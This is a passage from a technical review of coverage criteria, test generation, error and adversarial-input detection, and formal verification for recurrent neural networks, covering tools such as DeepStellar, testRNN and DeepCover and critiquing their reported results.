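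The training data would score 100% on state coverage and 0% on boundary coverage. High state coverage means that the tests revisit much of the region covered by the training data, while boundary coverage measures how much of the surrounding region they reach. Full boundary coverage may be impossible, since nobody knows which unvisited cells an input can reach.

Transition coverage applies the first formula to moves between states. If δ_M and δ_T are the sets of transitions in training and in the tests, then

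transition coverage = |δ_T ∩ δ_M| / |δ_M|.

Suppose the training runs in the example contain two input classes, x and y, and these transitions:

| From | Input | To | Probability in training | Do the tests take it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | x | (0,1) | 1 | yes |
| (0,1) | x | (1,1) | 1 | yes |
| (1,1) | x | (1,2) | 0.75 | no |
| (1,1) | x | (0,1) | 0.25 | yes |
| (1,1) | y | (2,2) | 1 | no |
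| (1,2) | y | (2,2) | 1 | no |

The tests take three of the six transitions, so transition coverage is 1/2. They also move from (1,1) to (1,0), but this transition does not count because it never happened in training.

Weighted input coverage also takes into account which inputs the tests try in each state and how common the resulting transitions were:

weighted input coverage = Σ Pₓ(s, s') / (number of state–input pairs in training).

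The sum covers every state–input pair (s, x) that occurs in both training and the tests, and every state s' that the tests reach from s. Training contains five such pairs. The terms add up to 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25, and dividing by five gives a score of 0.45. The more common move from (1,1) to (1,2) would have added 0.75, instead of the 0.25 added by the rare move in the tests.

DeepCruiser has a simpler variant, input space coverage, which counts only the pairs and gives 3/5 here. Its published formula is flawed because it counts every input class that the tests try in a training state, even if training never used that class there. Tests that tried both x and y in the three states they share with training would score 6/5.

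DeepStellar uses weighted criteria instead of input-based ones. It gives each state and transition a weight, which by default increases with its frequency in training, and adds up the weights of those that the tests reach. Inverting the weights gives more credit for reaching rare states, which may be more useful for finding unusual faults.

### The test loop

A coverage score can also guide the search for new tests. DeepCruiser starts with a queue of recordings, called seeds, and repeats these steps:

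1. Choose a recording from the queue.
2. Apply a random change that should leave the spoken words the same, such as adding white noise, shifting the pitch, changing the speed or volume, or trimming silence.
3. Run the network on the changed recording, the mutant, and compare its transcript with the expected one.
4. If the word error rate exceeds a threshold, save the mutant as a failed test. The word error rate is the number of inserted, deleted and replaced words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.
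5. If the mutant passes and raises coverage, add it to the queue so that later rounds can change it further.

Nobody has to transcribe the mutants, because a mutant should have the same correct transcript as its seed. This assumption can fail if several changes add up and make the speech unintelligible to people as well. Du and colleagues therefore limited the strength of each change and changed the volume, speed and clarity of a recording at most once each. They also checked by hand that the seeds were of good quality. Some failed tests may still be recordings that a person could not understand either.

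The same loop would work for a classifier of shop sessions if the change inserted a browsing event, but not if it replaced one event with another.

### Twelve hours on a speech recogniser

Du and colleagues tested DeepCruiser on version 0.3.0 of DeepSpeech, Mozilla's speech-to-text program, whose LSTM has a hidden state of 2,048 numbers. They recorded its runs on a random 20% of the training data, which produced about 90 billion numbers, or 44 million hidden vectors. They kept three principal components and built four grids. Starting from 100 recordings, the loop ran for 12 hours with basic state coverage as its guide, the only one of the five criteria they evaluated:

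| Intervals per component | Cells in the grid | States visited in training | Coverage of the 100 seeds | Coverage after 12 hours | States gained (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 553 | 26.1% | 43.2% | 95 |
| 20 | 8,000 | 3,291 | 20.1% | 40.5% | 670 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 40,589 | 12.3% | 36.2% | 9,700 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 263,106 | 5.5% | 28.4% | 60,000 |

Du and colleagues conclude that the loop is more effective with a finer grid, since coverage grew by 416% of its initial value on the finest grid and by only 66% on the coarsest. Most of this difference arises because coverage started lower on the finest grid. Coverage rose by 22.9 percentage points on the finest grid and 17.1 on the coarsest, and the grid with 50 intervals gained slightly more than the finest one.

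The experiment also did not compare the method with random testing. Twelve hours of random changes to the same 100 recordings would have reached some new states too, so these figures do not show how much the coverage feedback contributed. The model was built from only 20% of the training data, so some cells that count as unvisited are probably cells that the network visited on the other 80%.

### How the grid changes the score

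In the extreme case of a grid with a single cell, any test set has a state coverage of 100%. If the cells are so small that each contains only one training vector, almost any new test set scores close to zero. In DeepStellar, Du and colleagues measured the same 100 recordings on three grids for an earlier version of DeepSpeech:

| Components | Intervals | States visited in training | State coverage | Weighted state coverage | Transition coverage |
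|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 595 | 67.9% | 99.7% | 23.5% |
| 6 | 10 | 65,550 | 13.7% | 81.1% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 20 | 1,373,236 | 1.7% | 22.9% | 0.1% |

The tests and the network are the same in every row, so a target such as "80% state coverage" is meaningless unless the grid is specified. Even with the same grid size, coverage is not comparable between systems. With three components and ten intervals, 100 recordings reached 67.9% coverage here but 26.1% in the DeepCruiser experiment, which used a different version of DeepSpeech.

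The choice of grid also determines which mutants the loop keeps. In the DeepCruiser study, Du and colleagues made 100 slightly changed copies of each of 100 recordings. They measured the overlap between each copy and its original as the number of abstract states both visited divided by the number either visited. On the coarsest grid, more than 5% of the copies had an overlap of at least 0.9, so their abstract states hardly differed from those of the originals. On the finest, over 85% had an overlap of at most 0.1, although the changes were meant to sound the same to a listener. With such a fine grid, nearly any change leads to states the original did not visit, so the loop can raise coverage without finding behaviour that differs in any important way.

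Very fine grids also make the transition probabilities unreliable. With six components and 40 intervals, DeepStellar's model of the earlier DeepSpeech version has 15.8 million states but only 38.3 million transitions, fewer than 2.5 per state. Many of its probabilities are likely based on just one or two recorded steps.

*DeepStellar* tried 13 grid sizes and chose among them by how well the overlap between two runs reflected a difference in the network's outputs. This ties the choice to behaviour that matters to a user, but the selection has to be repeated for every network. *Marble* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2020) refines the abstraction step by step instead of fixing it in advance, though it uses the abstraction to measure robustness, not coverage.

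### Guided and random testing

The DeepStellar study includes the comparison that was missing from the speech experiment. The researchers trained an LSTM and a GRU to read images of handwritten digits row by row. Starting from 100 correctly classified images, they ran each testing method for six hours and averaged five runs. These are the results for the LSTM, on a grid with three components and ten intervals:

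| Method | State coverage | Transition coverage | Misclassified images found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 seeds alone | 54.6% | 15.1% | – |
| Guided by state coverage | 97.8% | 53.4% | 87,596 |
| Guided by transition coverage | 97.8% | 96.4% | 41,614 |
| Random | 86.2% | 73.9% | 2,219 |

Guidance raises the coverage score it targets, though random testing already reached 86% of the states. Guidance by states gave lower transition coverage than random testing. A loop guided only by state coverage discards mutants that visit known states in a new order, so it does little to explore new transitions. Guidance by transitions reached at least as high a coverage on both criteria but found fewer than half as many errors, so higher coverage does not necessarily mean that a search finds more errors.

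The size of the advantage over random testing is uncertain because it differed widely between two networks with almost the same accuracy. State-guided testing found 39 times as many misclassified images as random testing on the LSTM, but only 3.5 times as many on the GRU (69,777 against 19,738). Random testing found nine times as many on the GRU as on the LSTM.

Boundary coverage barely increased. The best method covered only 2% of the cells within three steps of a training state. The remaining cells may be unreachable through small changes to 100 images, or through any input.

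### Measuring the values inside an LSTM

A grid represents the hidden vector as a point in space and does not account for what its parts do. Two other tools, testRNN and RNN-Test, measure the network's internal values directly. An LSTM passes two vectors from step to step, a cell state c that serves as long-term memory and a hidden state h that is also its output. Its forget gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of each entry in c to keep.

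Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks*, define conditions on these values and count how many of them the tests meet at least once:

- Boundary coverage has one condition per step, which is that the average of the forget gate is close to the highest value seen in training. After scaling the training values to run from 0 to 1, they set the threshold at 0.8. Despite its name, this criterion has nothing to do with the boundary cells of a grid.
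- Step-wise coverage requires a large change in the hidden state at a given step. Let p be the sum of the positive entries of h and q the sum of the negative ones. The change at step t is |pₜ − pₜ₋₁| + |qₜ − qₜ₋₁|, and the threshold is 0.6 on the same kind of scale.
- Temporal coverage follows |p + q| over a stretch of steps. It divides the stretch into five segments, averages each segment and replaces the average with one of three letters for low, medium or high. There are 3⁵ = 243 possible patterns.

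For example, if h changes from (0.5, 0.3, −0.2) to (0.1, 0.3, −0.6), p falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and q from −0.2 to −0.6, so the change is 0.8. In a film review, words such as "horrible" and "fun" cause larger changes than "movie" or "had". But adding up the entries loses information. A change from (0.5, 0.3, −0.2) to (0.3, 0.5, −0.2) counts as zero, even if the network's output depends on which of the first two entries is larger.

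For the digit network, the researchers looked at rows 4 to 24 of each image, which gives 21 conditions for each of the first two criteria. With so few conditions, a tester can see which ones are unmet and at which step. The scores also depend on how varied the tests are. Boundary coverage was 10% when all 5,000 tests came from images of one digit and 95% when they came from all ten. Neuron coverage, an older criterion for image networks that counts how many units exceed a threshold at least once, was already 93% with a single digit.

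The testRNN tool first changes inputs at random. When coverage stops rising, it uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes changed copies of the tests closest to meeting an unmet condition and keeps the closest of those copies. On the digit network, 10,000 random tests met 57% of the boundary conditions and 52% of the step-wise ones. With the genetic algorithm, the same number of tests met all of them, but the number of misclassified images rose only from 226 to 244.

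In *testRNN*, an earlier description of the tool, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019) deliberately avoided using coverage as a target, to prevent tests that merely satisfy the criteria. The later version does target coverage, and a score of 100% from tests designed to reach it is weaker evidence of thorough testing than the same score from tests chosen for another reason.

#### testRNN and DeepStellar on the same network

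Huang and colleagues also compared their testRNN criteria with DeepStellar's. They generated 100,000 tests from 100 digit images with each tool, reduced each set to the tests needed for its score on its own tool's criteria, and then measured it by the other tool's criteria. The testRNN set reached 78% of DeepStellar's states and 64% of its transitions, about as many as DeepStellar's own tests did. DeepStellar's sets met at most 10% of testRNN's boundary conditions and 24% of its step-wise ones.

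The second result exaggerates the difference. The 100 original images alone met 14% and 38% of these conditions, so the reduction must have removed tests that met them. Because DeepStellar's coverage never reached 100%, Huang and colleagues also suggest that some of its targets may be impossible to meet. This can't explain the shortfall in state and transition coverage, since the network met all of those targets on its training data. More likely, small changes to 100 images do not lead to all of these states.

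### Coverage without training data

DeepStellar and testRNN both use the training data to set their grids or thresholds. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *RNN-Test*, define two criteria that do not. Hidden state coverage counts an entry of a hidden vector as covered if it has been the largest entry in that vector:

hidden state coverage = (entries that have been the largest in their vector) / (all entries).

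The reasoning is that the largest entry often has the most influence on the next prediction. Barring ties, one input makes only one entry per vector the largest, so with 128 entries, an input covers less than 1% of them, and full coverage takes at least 128 inputs. This explains why Guo and colleagues found very low coverage with small test sets.

Cell state coverage applies only to LSTMs. It takes the tanh of every entry in the cell state, divides the range from −1 to 1 into five sections, and measures the share of entries that fall into each. Most values lie in the middle, so the search concentrates on the outer sections.

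Guo and colleagues found that neuron coverage is too easy to satisfy on a recurrent network. Their language model had two layers and ten time steps, which they counted as 20 neurons, and four or fewer inputs were enough to reach 100% coverage. Once coverage reaches 100%, it cannot distinguish a good test set from a poor one.

RNN-Test computes how to change the input to increase entries that are close to being covered, instead of relying on random changes to raise coverage. It also tries to raise the previous hidden state and the current cell state while lowering the current hidden state. These values normally rise together, so the search steers the network toward unusual combinations of them. The program adds the resulting change to the sound when the input is speech, and replaces a word or character with the nearest one in that direction when the input is text.

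Coverage guidance seems to contribute only part of the effect. The language model's perplexity, which is higher when it predicts text badly, was 150 on the original sentences and 230 when words were replaced at random. Coverage guidance alone raised it only to 238, while the full method guided by hidden state coverage raised it to 285.

RNN-Test produced misclassified versions of 348 out of 500 digit images, while testRNN had earlier found 63 in 2,000 tests. The two figures come from different networks and from methods with different aims. RNN-Test alters each image to cause an error and stops once it succeeds, whereas testRNN is designed to generate a varied test set.

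### Newer criteria for stateful systems

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* by Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) surveys 89 studies published up to April 2025. Most of the coverage criteria it lists are for feedforward networks, which keep no memory between inputs. Its criteria for recurrent networks come from only three projects: DeepStellar, testRNN and RNN-Test. It omits *DeepCover* (2024), which also measures coverage on a state machine extracted from the network.

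The survey also covers agents trained by reinforcement learning, which choose a series of actions in an environment. Researchers have adapted the grid to these agents' observations and actions. One criterion divides the range of states explored in training into equal sections and counts how many the tests reach, and another counts pairs of states and actions. These sections describe the environment, such as a vehicle's position, so they are easier to interpret than regions of a hidden vector. However, they contain less information about the agent's memory, because a recurrent agent can be in the same place with very different hidden states.

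The survey lists only one criterion for transformers, and it measures activity in the attention layers. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) still describes neuron coverage as largely unexplored for such models.

*AgentAssay* (2026) applies state coverage to AI agents that carry out tasks in several steps. An agent's state consists of its place in the workflow, its variables (such as the results of tools it has used) and a code computed from the recent conversation. Since conversations can take endlessly many forms, an abstraction maps these states to a finite set. If the tests visit n different abstract states, then

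state-space coverage = 1 − e^(−n/λ),

where λ is the number of abstract states that testers expect for this kind of agent. The formula avoids the need to know how many states exist. With λ = 50, the first 50 states bring the score to 63% and the next 50 to 86%, and it never quite reaches 100%.

The score depends on λ, much as DeepStellar's depends on the grid. With λ set to 200, the same 50 states would score 22%. The score also depends on the abstraction. If it kept the code for the conversation unchanged, almost every new wording would count as a new state, so rephrasing the same request could raise the score.

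## Whether coverage and abstract states predict errors

Raising coverage helps a tester only if test sets with higher coverage find more faults. Coverage-guided methods generally assume this, but a survey by Guo and colleagues lists the link between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. Once a network is in use, a monitor could record which abstract states an input visits and warn when the network is likely to get it wrong, but only if those states help predict errors.

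### Altered recordings and transcription errors

In the DeepCruiser study, Du and colleagues compared 10,000 altered versions of 100 recordings with the originals, which DeepSpeech had transcribed perfectly. Versions that shared fewer abstract states with their original tended to have a higher word error rate.

They call this correlation strong but show it only in a plot. For DeepStellar, Du and colleagues measured it with Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 if more overlap always goes with a smaller change in the transcript, and 0 if there is no consistent trend. Across 13 grids and two versions of DeepSpeech, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to −0.62. It was strongest with six components and ten intervals. With 40 intervals it almost vanished for one of the two versions, so a finer grid strengthens the correlation only up to a point.

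The strength of the alterations could explain much of this correlation. Louder noise moves the hidden vectors further from their original path and also makes the words harder to recognise. To rule this out, one would compare alterations of the same kind and strength and check whether those with less overlap still cause more errors. Some correlation is also almost inevitable because the network computes its transcript from the hidden vectors.

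Overlap with one original also differs from coverage. An altered recording that shares no states with its original has zero overlap, but it adds no coverage if other tests have already visited every state it enters.

Another DeepStellar experiment comes closer to testing coverage itself. Du and colleagues started with 100 correctly transcribed recordings and added either 1,100 slightly altered recordings or 1,100 adversarial ones, which an attack program had changed imperceptibly so that DeepSpeech would output a chosen command. The table shows the resulting state coverage:

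| Components | Intervals | Originals only | With slightly altered recordings | With adversarial recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 67.9% | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| 6 | 10 | 13.7% | 26.0% | 35.4% |
| 6 | 20 | 1.7% | 7.2% | 13.9% |

The adversarial recordings added about twice as much coverage as the others on the two finer grids, but no more on the coarse grid. Audible distortion can't explain the difference on the finer grids. However, these were extreme errors, in which the network replaced a whole sentence with an unrelated command. A recording that causes a single wrong word might add much less coverage.

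### Accuracy in covered regions

*DeepCover* offers a statistical comparison. It groups the hidden vectors by k-means instead of a grid, which produced between 15 and 100 abstract states per network. Most of its coverage criteria concern the state in which an input ends. For example, one measures how many of the states where no training input ended are the final state of some test input.

They trained networks on handwritten digits and on eight spoken commands and generated 1,000 test sets of 1,000 altered inputs each. For every set, they computed the network's accuracy on all inputs and on only those inputs that reach the region a criterion counts. They then compared the two collections of accuracies with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.

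The difference was significant for new final states and for DeepStellar's transition coverage on every network. For DeepStellar's basic state coverage, it was significant in only one of six cases on digits, but in all four on spoken commands.

A significant difference here does not mean that higher coverage reveals more faults. Accuracy could be higher in the region than overall, in which case concentrating tests there would uncover fewer errors. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is also sensitive to differences in spread. If a network is right 95% of the time everywhere, its accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points on 1,000 inputs but 3.1 points on a subset of 50. With 1,000 test sets, the test would easily detect this difference, even though inputs in the region are no more error-prone than the rest. A more direct analysis would have compared the number of errors in test sets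 with high and low coverage.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

The strongest evidence against coverage as a predictor of errors comes from Harel-Canada and colleagues' 2020 study of neuron coverage in feed-forward networks. According to the summary in *DeepCover*, they found that increasing neuron coverage is neither strongly nor positively correlated with finding defects.

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested coverage criteria for single neurons and combinations of neurons on language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and T5. Unlike the speech experiments with 10,000 altered recordings, their tests included a control, comparing inputs that cause errors with inputs that merely contain noise. The erroneous inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than the noisy ones. Ren and colleagues conclude that erroneous inputs raise coverage mostly because they are new to the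 test set, not because the model gets them wrong.

Coverage was better at measuring variety. It tracked how diverse the inputs were in 26 of 33 configurations, and how evenly they represented the categories in 30. Using it to guide test generation increased the number of adversarial inputs by only a few percent (the paper gives both 3.35% and 4.56%).

These results do not apply directly to state models, which group whole hidden vectors and can record the order in which the network visits them. On recurrent networks, abstract states guided testing better than neuron coverage did. In the six-hour comparison on digits, Du and colleagues also ran DeepTest, a tool guided by neuron coverage, which found 300 misclassified images for the LSTM and 244 for the GRU. Random testing found far more, and guidance by abstract states found more still. Guo and colleagues likewise report that, for RNN-Test,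 their state coverage was a better guide than neuron coverage.

State models are also open to the objection that an unusual input may still be classified correctly. The comparison of adversarial and slightly altered recordings is the closest equivalent to Ren and colleagues' control, and its result depended on the grid.

### A fair comparison with random testing

One could test whether a coverage score predicts fault finding by drawing many equal-sized test sets from the same pool of labelled inputs and comparing each set's coverage with the number of faults it reveals. The sets must be the same size because a larger set usually has higher coverage and reveals more faults.

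Testing whether coverage is a good guide requires a different experiment. Guided and random testing should start from the same seeds, apply the same changes and use the same total computing time, including the time it takes to build the state model. In the comparison on digits, both methods had the same seeds and running time, but three aspects leave the size of the advantage in doubt:

- Du and colleagues counted every misclassified image. Guidance by states found about 876 per seed for the LSTM, and many of these may be near-copies that expose the same weakness. If one counted each combination of seed and wrong digit only once, there could be at most 900 faults.
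- Because a guided loop changes some mutants repeatedly, its images can drift further from the originals. A random tester that returns passing mutants to the queue by chance would show how much of the advantage comes from these accumulated changes.
- In their abstract, Du and colleagues put the advantage over random testing at three times. This fits the GRU but not the LSTM, so the count for random testing on the LSTM may be a misprint.

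### Detecting adversarial inputs during operation

DeepStellar also uses abstract states to detect adversarial inputs while a network is running. DeepSpeech transcribes each incoming recording, and a text-to-speech program reads the transcript aloud. DeepSpeech then processes this clean recording, and the detector measures how many abstract states the two runs share. The overlap should be high for an ordinary recording. It should be low for an adversarial recording, which sounds like one sentence but is transcribed as another. For images of digits, the detector compares the input with training images of the digit that the network reported.

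Any such detector needs a threshold below which the overlap triggers an alarm. A higher threshold catches more adversarial inputs but causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of adversarial inputs caught against the share of ordinary inputs flagged at every threshold. The area under this curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input has a lower overlap than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The AUC is 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

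DeepStellar detects adversarial recordings with an AUC of 89% and adversarial images with an AUC of 97%. Du and colleagues describe these figures as the shares of inputs detected, which AUC does not measure. Both figures are also the best results from 26 combinations of 13 grids and two measures of overlap. For recordings, half of the combinations had an AUC of about 50%. Most of these used fine grids, on which even two ordinary recordings of the same sentence may share hardly any states. Anyone who deploys the detector must therefore choose the grid on separate data. The tests also didn't include attacks designed to evade the detector, which a real attacker might use.

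### Estimating robustness word by word

*Marble* estimates how easily a small change to an input would alter the network's output. In a text, the robustness at a word is the probability that the output directly after that word stays the same when a random synonym replaces the word. Suppose "that" becomes "the", becomes "this" or stays the same, each with probability 1/3. If only "the" changes the output, the robustness at this word is 2/3.

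Du and colleagues compute these values for the training texts and group hidden vectors with similar values. They start with one abstract state. When the values within a state differ too much, they split it in two and train a support vector machine to draw the boundary. For a new text, Marble looks up the average value for the current abstract state and the word's group of synonyms, so it doesn't need to try any replacements. This takes 0.03 seconds for a news title and about one second for a film review.

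To test the estimates, they replaced one word in each text with a random synonym and recorded how often the network's classification changed:

| Texts | Least robust word | Random word | Most robust word |
|---|---|---|---|
| News titles | 20.1% | 11.7% | 4.2% |
| Online comments | 9.4% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Film reviews | 3.8% | 1.7% | 1.1% |

The estimates do identify the more fragile words. Du and colleagues also found the estimates more accurate than those of POPQORN, a verification tool that took 53 minutes per title on average, but they compared the two on only 42 titles. POPQORN is also designed for continuous changes to numeric inputs, not for swapping words. For short texts, it is simpler to run the network on every possible replacement, which gives exact values. A nine-word title with five synonyms per word has only 45 single-word replacements.

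New texts often contain transitions that the model has never recorded. On average, these made up 40% of the transitions for news titles, 21% for film reviews and 11% for online comments. A high score also doesn't mean the output is correct, since a network can give the same wrong answer for every synonym.

### Predicting ordinary errors

*DeepCover* trained a decision tree to predict networks' errors on altered digits and spoken commands from six features of the path through the abstract states. The tree's AUC was between 87% and 93%, compared with 79% to 87% when the states came from DeepStellar's grid.

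The path itself contributed little. The most important feature, with 78% of the total importance, was the share of training inputs ending in the same final state as the new input that also got the same label from the network. If the network labelled 95% of the training inputs ending in a state "stop" and 5% "go", a new input that ends there with the label "go" is suspicious. The number of such training inputs accounted for another 13%, and the probability of the whole path for less than 1%.

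A monitor may therefore not need a state model for this task. A classifier already computes a probability for each label from its final hidden vector, and a low probability for the chosen label is a common warning sign of an error. The DeepCover experiments do not include this baseline, so they do not show whether the abstract states add any information to it.

#### False alarms when errors are rare

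The AUC does not depend on how common errors are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. If the suspicion scores for correct and wrong outputs follow normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with an AUC of 90% can catch 80% of errors while flagging about 17% of correct outputs. For 10,000 inputs, this gives:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Share of alarms that are real errors |
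|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 850 | 82% |
| 5% | 400 | 1,615 | 20% |
| 1% | 80 | 1,683 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 1,698 | 0.5% |

The first row matches DeepStellar's experiments, which used equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial inputs. The networks in the DeepCover experiments were more than 95% accurate on their original test data, so the second row would be the best case in normal use.

With a stricter threshold, the same detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more errors. If it flags only 1% of correct outputs, it catches about 30% of errors. About 61% of its alarms are then real if 5% of all outputs are wrong, and about 23% if 1% are wrong.

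Which threshold is better depends on what happens after an alarm. DeepCover mentions wheelchairs that respond to spoken commands. With the first threshold and an error rate of 5%, such a wheelchair would ask its user to repeat one command in five and would still carry out one command in 100 wrongly.

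## Exact guarantees and what they require

A random sample can bound how often a network breaks a requirement, but it can't rule out violations on words that the sample is unlikely to contain. A proof that covers all words needs more information than the network's outputs on a sample, such as a limit on the network's number of states or a calculation with its weights. Some methods prove the requirement only for words up to a certain length.

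### What no algorithm can decide

With exact arithmetic, even a tiny network has unlimited memory. Suppose a network reads words of 0s and 1s and has a single hidden value h, which starts at 0. For each symbol x, it computes h' = h/2 + x/2. After the word 110, h is 0.375, or 0.011 in binary, where the digits after the point are the word written backwards. The network can store a word of any length in this one number.

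Marzouk and de la Higuera base their undecidability proofs on a similar encoding in base 4, which lets a hidden value act as a stack. Two stacks are enough to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. One hidden unit stays at 0 while the machine runs and switches to 1 when it halts. Marzouk and de la Higuera turn this network into a language model over an alphabet whose only letter is a. Until the machine halts, the model gives the word aⁿ the weight 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, as a one-state probabilistic automaton does. The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent only if the machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts.

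The theorems apply to language models with one hidden layer, ReLU units and rational weights that compute without rounding. The weights they assign to words need not add up to 1. For this class, no algorithm can do any of the following in every case:

- decide whether a network is equivalent to a given probabilistic or weighted automaton
- compute a distance between the two, if the distance is zero only when they are equivalent
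- decide whether a given DFA accepts any word to which the network assigns at least a weight c

The last problem is the same as checking a requirement if the DFA accepts the forbidden words and the network counts as accepting a word when the word's weight reaches c. Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether equivalence is also undecidable for sigmoid and tanh units. Bollig's proof concerns whether a network accepts any word, and he concludes from it that most non-trivial verification tasks for recurrent networks are undecidable. A proof may still exist for a particular network.

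If the network's weights form a probability distribution, then for any computable activation function it is decidable whether any word's probability under the network differs by more than c from its probability under the automaton. An algorithm can compare the two probabilities word by word until the words checked have a total probability of at least 1 − c under both models. Each remaining word then has a probability of at most c under both models, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than c. The answer may not be very informative, though, because it is "no" whenever every word has a probability below c under both models, even if the models favour completely different words.

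### Rounding and limits on length

Real networks round their numbers. If the example network stores h with 32 binary digits, h can encode only about the last 32 symbols. A network with finite precision is a finite-state machine, so every question about its language is decidable in principle, but the computation can take far too long.

Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, measure this difficulty for state space models, a recent recurrent architecture that competes with transformers. Each layer of such a model updates its hidden vector by

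hₜ = G(xₜ) hₜ₋₁ + u(xₜ),

where the matrix G and the vector u depend only on the layer's current input. The update is linear in the hidden vector, and a small feed-forward network then computes the layer's output. Alsmann and Lange study the problem of deciding whether a model accepts any word. To check a requirement, one can look for a word that the model accepts and the requirement's DFA rejects, which is a search of the same kind. These are their results for models in which G is a diagonal matrix:

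| Restriction | Complexity |
|---|---|
| None (exact arithmetic) | Undecidable |
| Precision grows with the logarithm of the word length | Undecidable |
| Words have at most n symbols | NP-complete |
| Numbers have a fixed size of at least six bits | PSPACE-complete |

Solutions to an NP-complete problem are easy to check, but no known algorithm can always find one efficiently. The third row gives running time relative to n. If we measure it relative to the number of digits in n instead, the problem becomes PSPACE-hard. A PSPACE problem can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, but this may take exponentially long.

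The algorithm for the last row tries out a word symbol by symbol and stores only the current hidden vectors and a counter. With L layers, d values per layer and b bits per value, it can stop after 2^(2Ldb) symbols, because any longer accepted word passes through the same combination of vectors twice, and cutting out the part in between leaves a shorter accepted word. For one layer with 100 values of 32 bits, the limit is 2⁶⁴⁰⁰ symbols. The same reasoning applies to other recurrent networks with fixed precision.

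The problem remains hard even with coarse rounding. For every LTLf formula, Alsmann and Lange construct a state space model that accepts exactly the reversals of the words that satisfy the formula. They reverse the words because the formula's operators refer to later positions, while the model has information only about earlier ones. The model's size is polynomial in the length of the formula, and its numbers need only six bits. Finding an accepted word is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether an LTLf formula can be satisfied, which is PSPACE-complete.

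Marzouk and de la Higuera also show that it is NP-hard to decide whether the probabilities assigned by a network and a probabilistic automaton differ by more than c on some word of at most N symbols. This holds even for LSTMs, GRUs and networks with finite precision. The network in their proof does not use its memory. The difficulty comes from the automaton, which can follow many paths on the same word, so the result does not show that comparing a network with a deterministic automaton is equally hard.

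If the words are short and the alphabet is small, one can test the network on every word. The online shop with three kinds of event has 9,841 possible sessions of up to eight events. Running the network on all of them shows whether it meets each requirement for sessions of these lengths, without an automaton. But there are 5.2 billion possible sessions of up to 20 events.

### A bound on the number of states

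A limit on the number of states can replace the limit on word length. The conformance test that Peled and colleagues used in black-box checking, known as the W-method, can then prove that a system and an automaton agree on all words. Suppose the automaton H is minimal and has n states, and the system has at most n + k. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) defines the test set as all words that consist of three parts in this order:

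1. a word from P, a set containing one word that leads to each state of H
2. any word of at most k + 1 symbols
3. a word from W, a set of suffixes that distinguishes every pair of states in H

For the shop's three-state automaton, P can be {λ, a, b} and W can be {λ, b}. If the network has at most three states, the test set has 17 different words. Allowing one extra state raises the number to 52, and allowing two raises it to 157.

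Passing these tests proves that the system and H are equivalent. The words in P lead the system to n different states, because the suffixes in W distinguish them. The system has at most k other states, each at most k symbols away from one of these n, so the test words reach every state and try every symbol there. If two of these words lead the system to the same state, the system gives the same verdicts after both for every suffix in W. H gives these verdicts too, so it must also be in the same state after both words. Each state of the system therefore corresponds to exactly one state of H, and all transitions match.

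The number of test words is on the order of n²·|Σ|ᵏ⁺¹, where |Σ| is the size of the alphabet. With 20 states, five symbols and k = 3, this gives 250,000 words. Khmelnitsky and colleagues used more random test words than that in an average run of their main experiment. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) gives a worst-case total length on the order of n³·|Σ|ᵏ⁺¹, or about five million symbols in this example. The test is therefore feasible if k is really 3.

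Justifying k is difficult. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes the number of extra states as a measure of uncertainty about the system. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) points out that even in ordinary software, one additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of extra states.

For a network with 100 memory values of 32 bits, the only certain upper limit is 2³²⁰⁰ states, a 964-digit number that would appear in the exponent of the formula. Far fewer states may be enough to describe the network's behaviour, since many hidden vectors can be equivalent, but its verdicts on test words can establish only a lower limit on the number needed. k would have to be at least 111 to test whether the digits network of Weiss and colleagues, with its 118-state automaton, follows its seven-state rule exactly. Even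 with two symbols, there would then be 2¹¹² possible middle parts of the maximum length.

A simple fault can require a large k. Suppose the shop network follows the cart rule except that it also permits a purchase after an a and exactly fifty e's. A DFA for its language has to count the e's, so it needs 53 states, 50 more than the DFA for correct sessions. A test set for k = 50 contains on the order of 10²⁵ words.

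*New Fault Domains* shows that such test sets also detect faults in many systems with far more than n + k states. This is probably because the proof above uses the number of states only to show that every state is within k symbols of a word in P. This result does not help with the counting fault, because the state after 50 e's is 50 symbols from the nearest word in P.

*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) describes conformance testing as a common way to answer equivalence queries when learning automata. If a network passes a test with k = 3, it either agrees with H on every word or has more than n + 3 states. This guarantee doesn't depend on a probability distribution, but the second possibility is usually more likely.

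### An automaton that accepts everything the network accepts

A successful check also applies to the network if the automaton accepts every word that the network accepts, even if it accepts other words too. To build such an automaton, we can divide the possible hidden vectors into regions and use the weights to calculate where the update function can send each region. The automaton needs a transition from one region to another if at least one vector in the first could move to the second.

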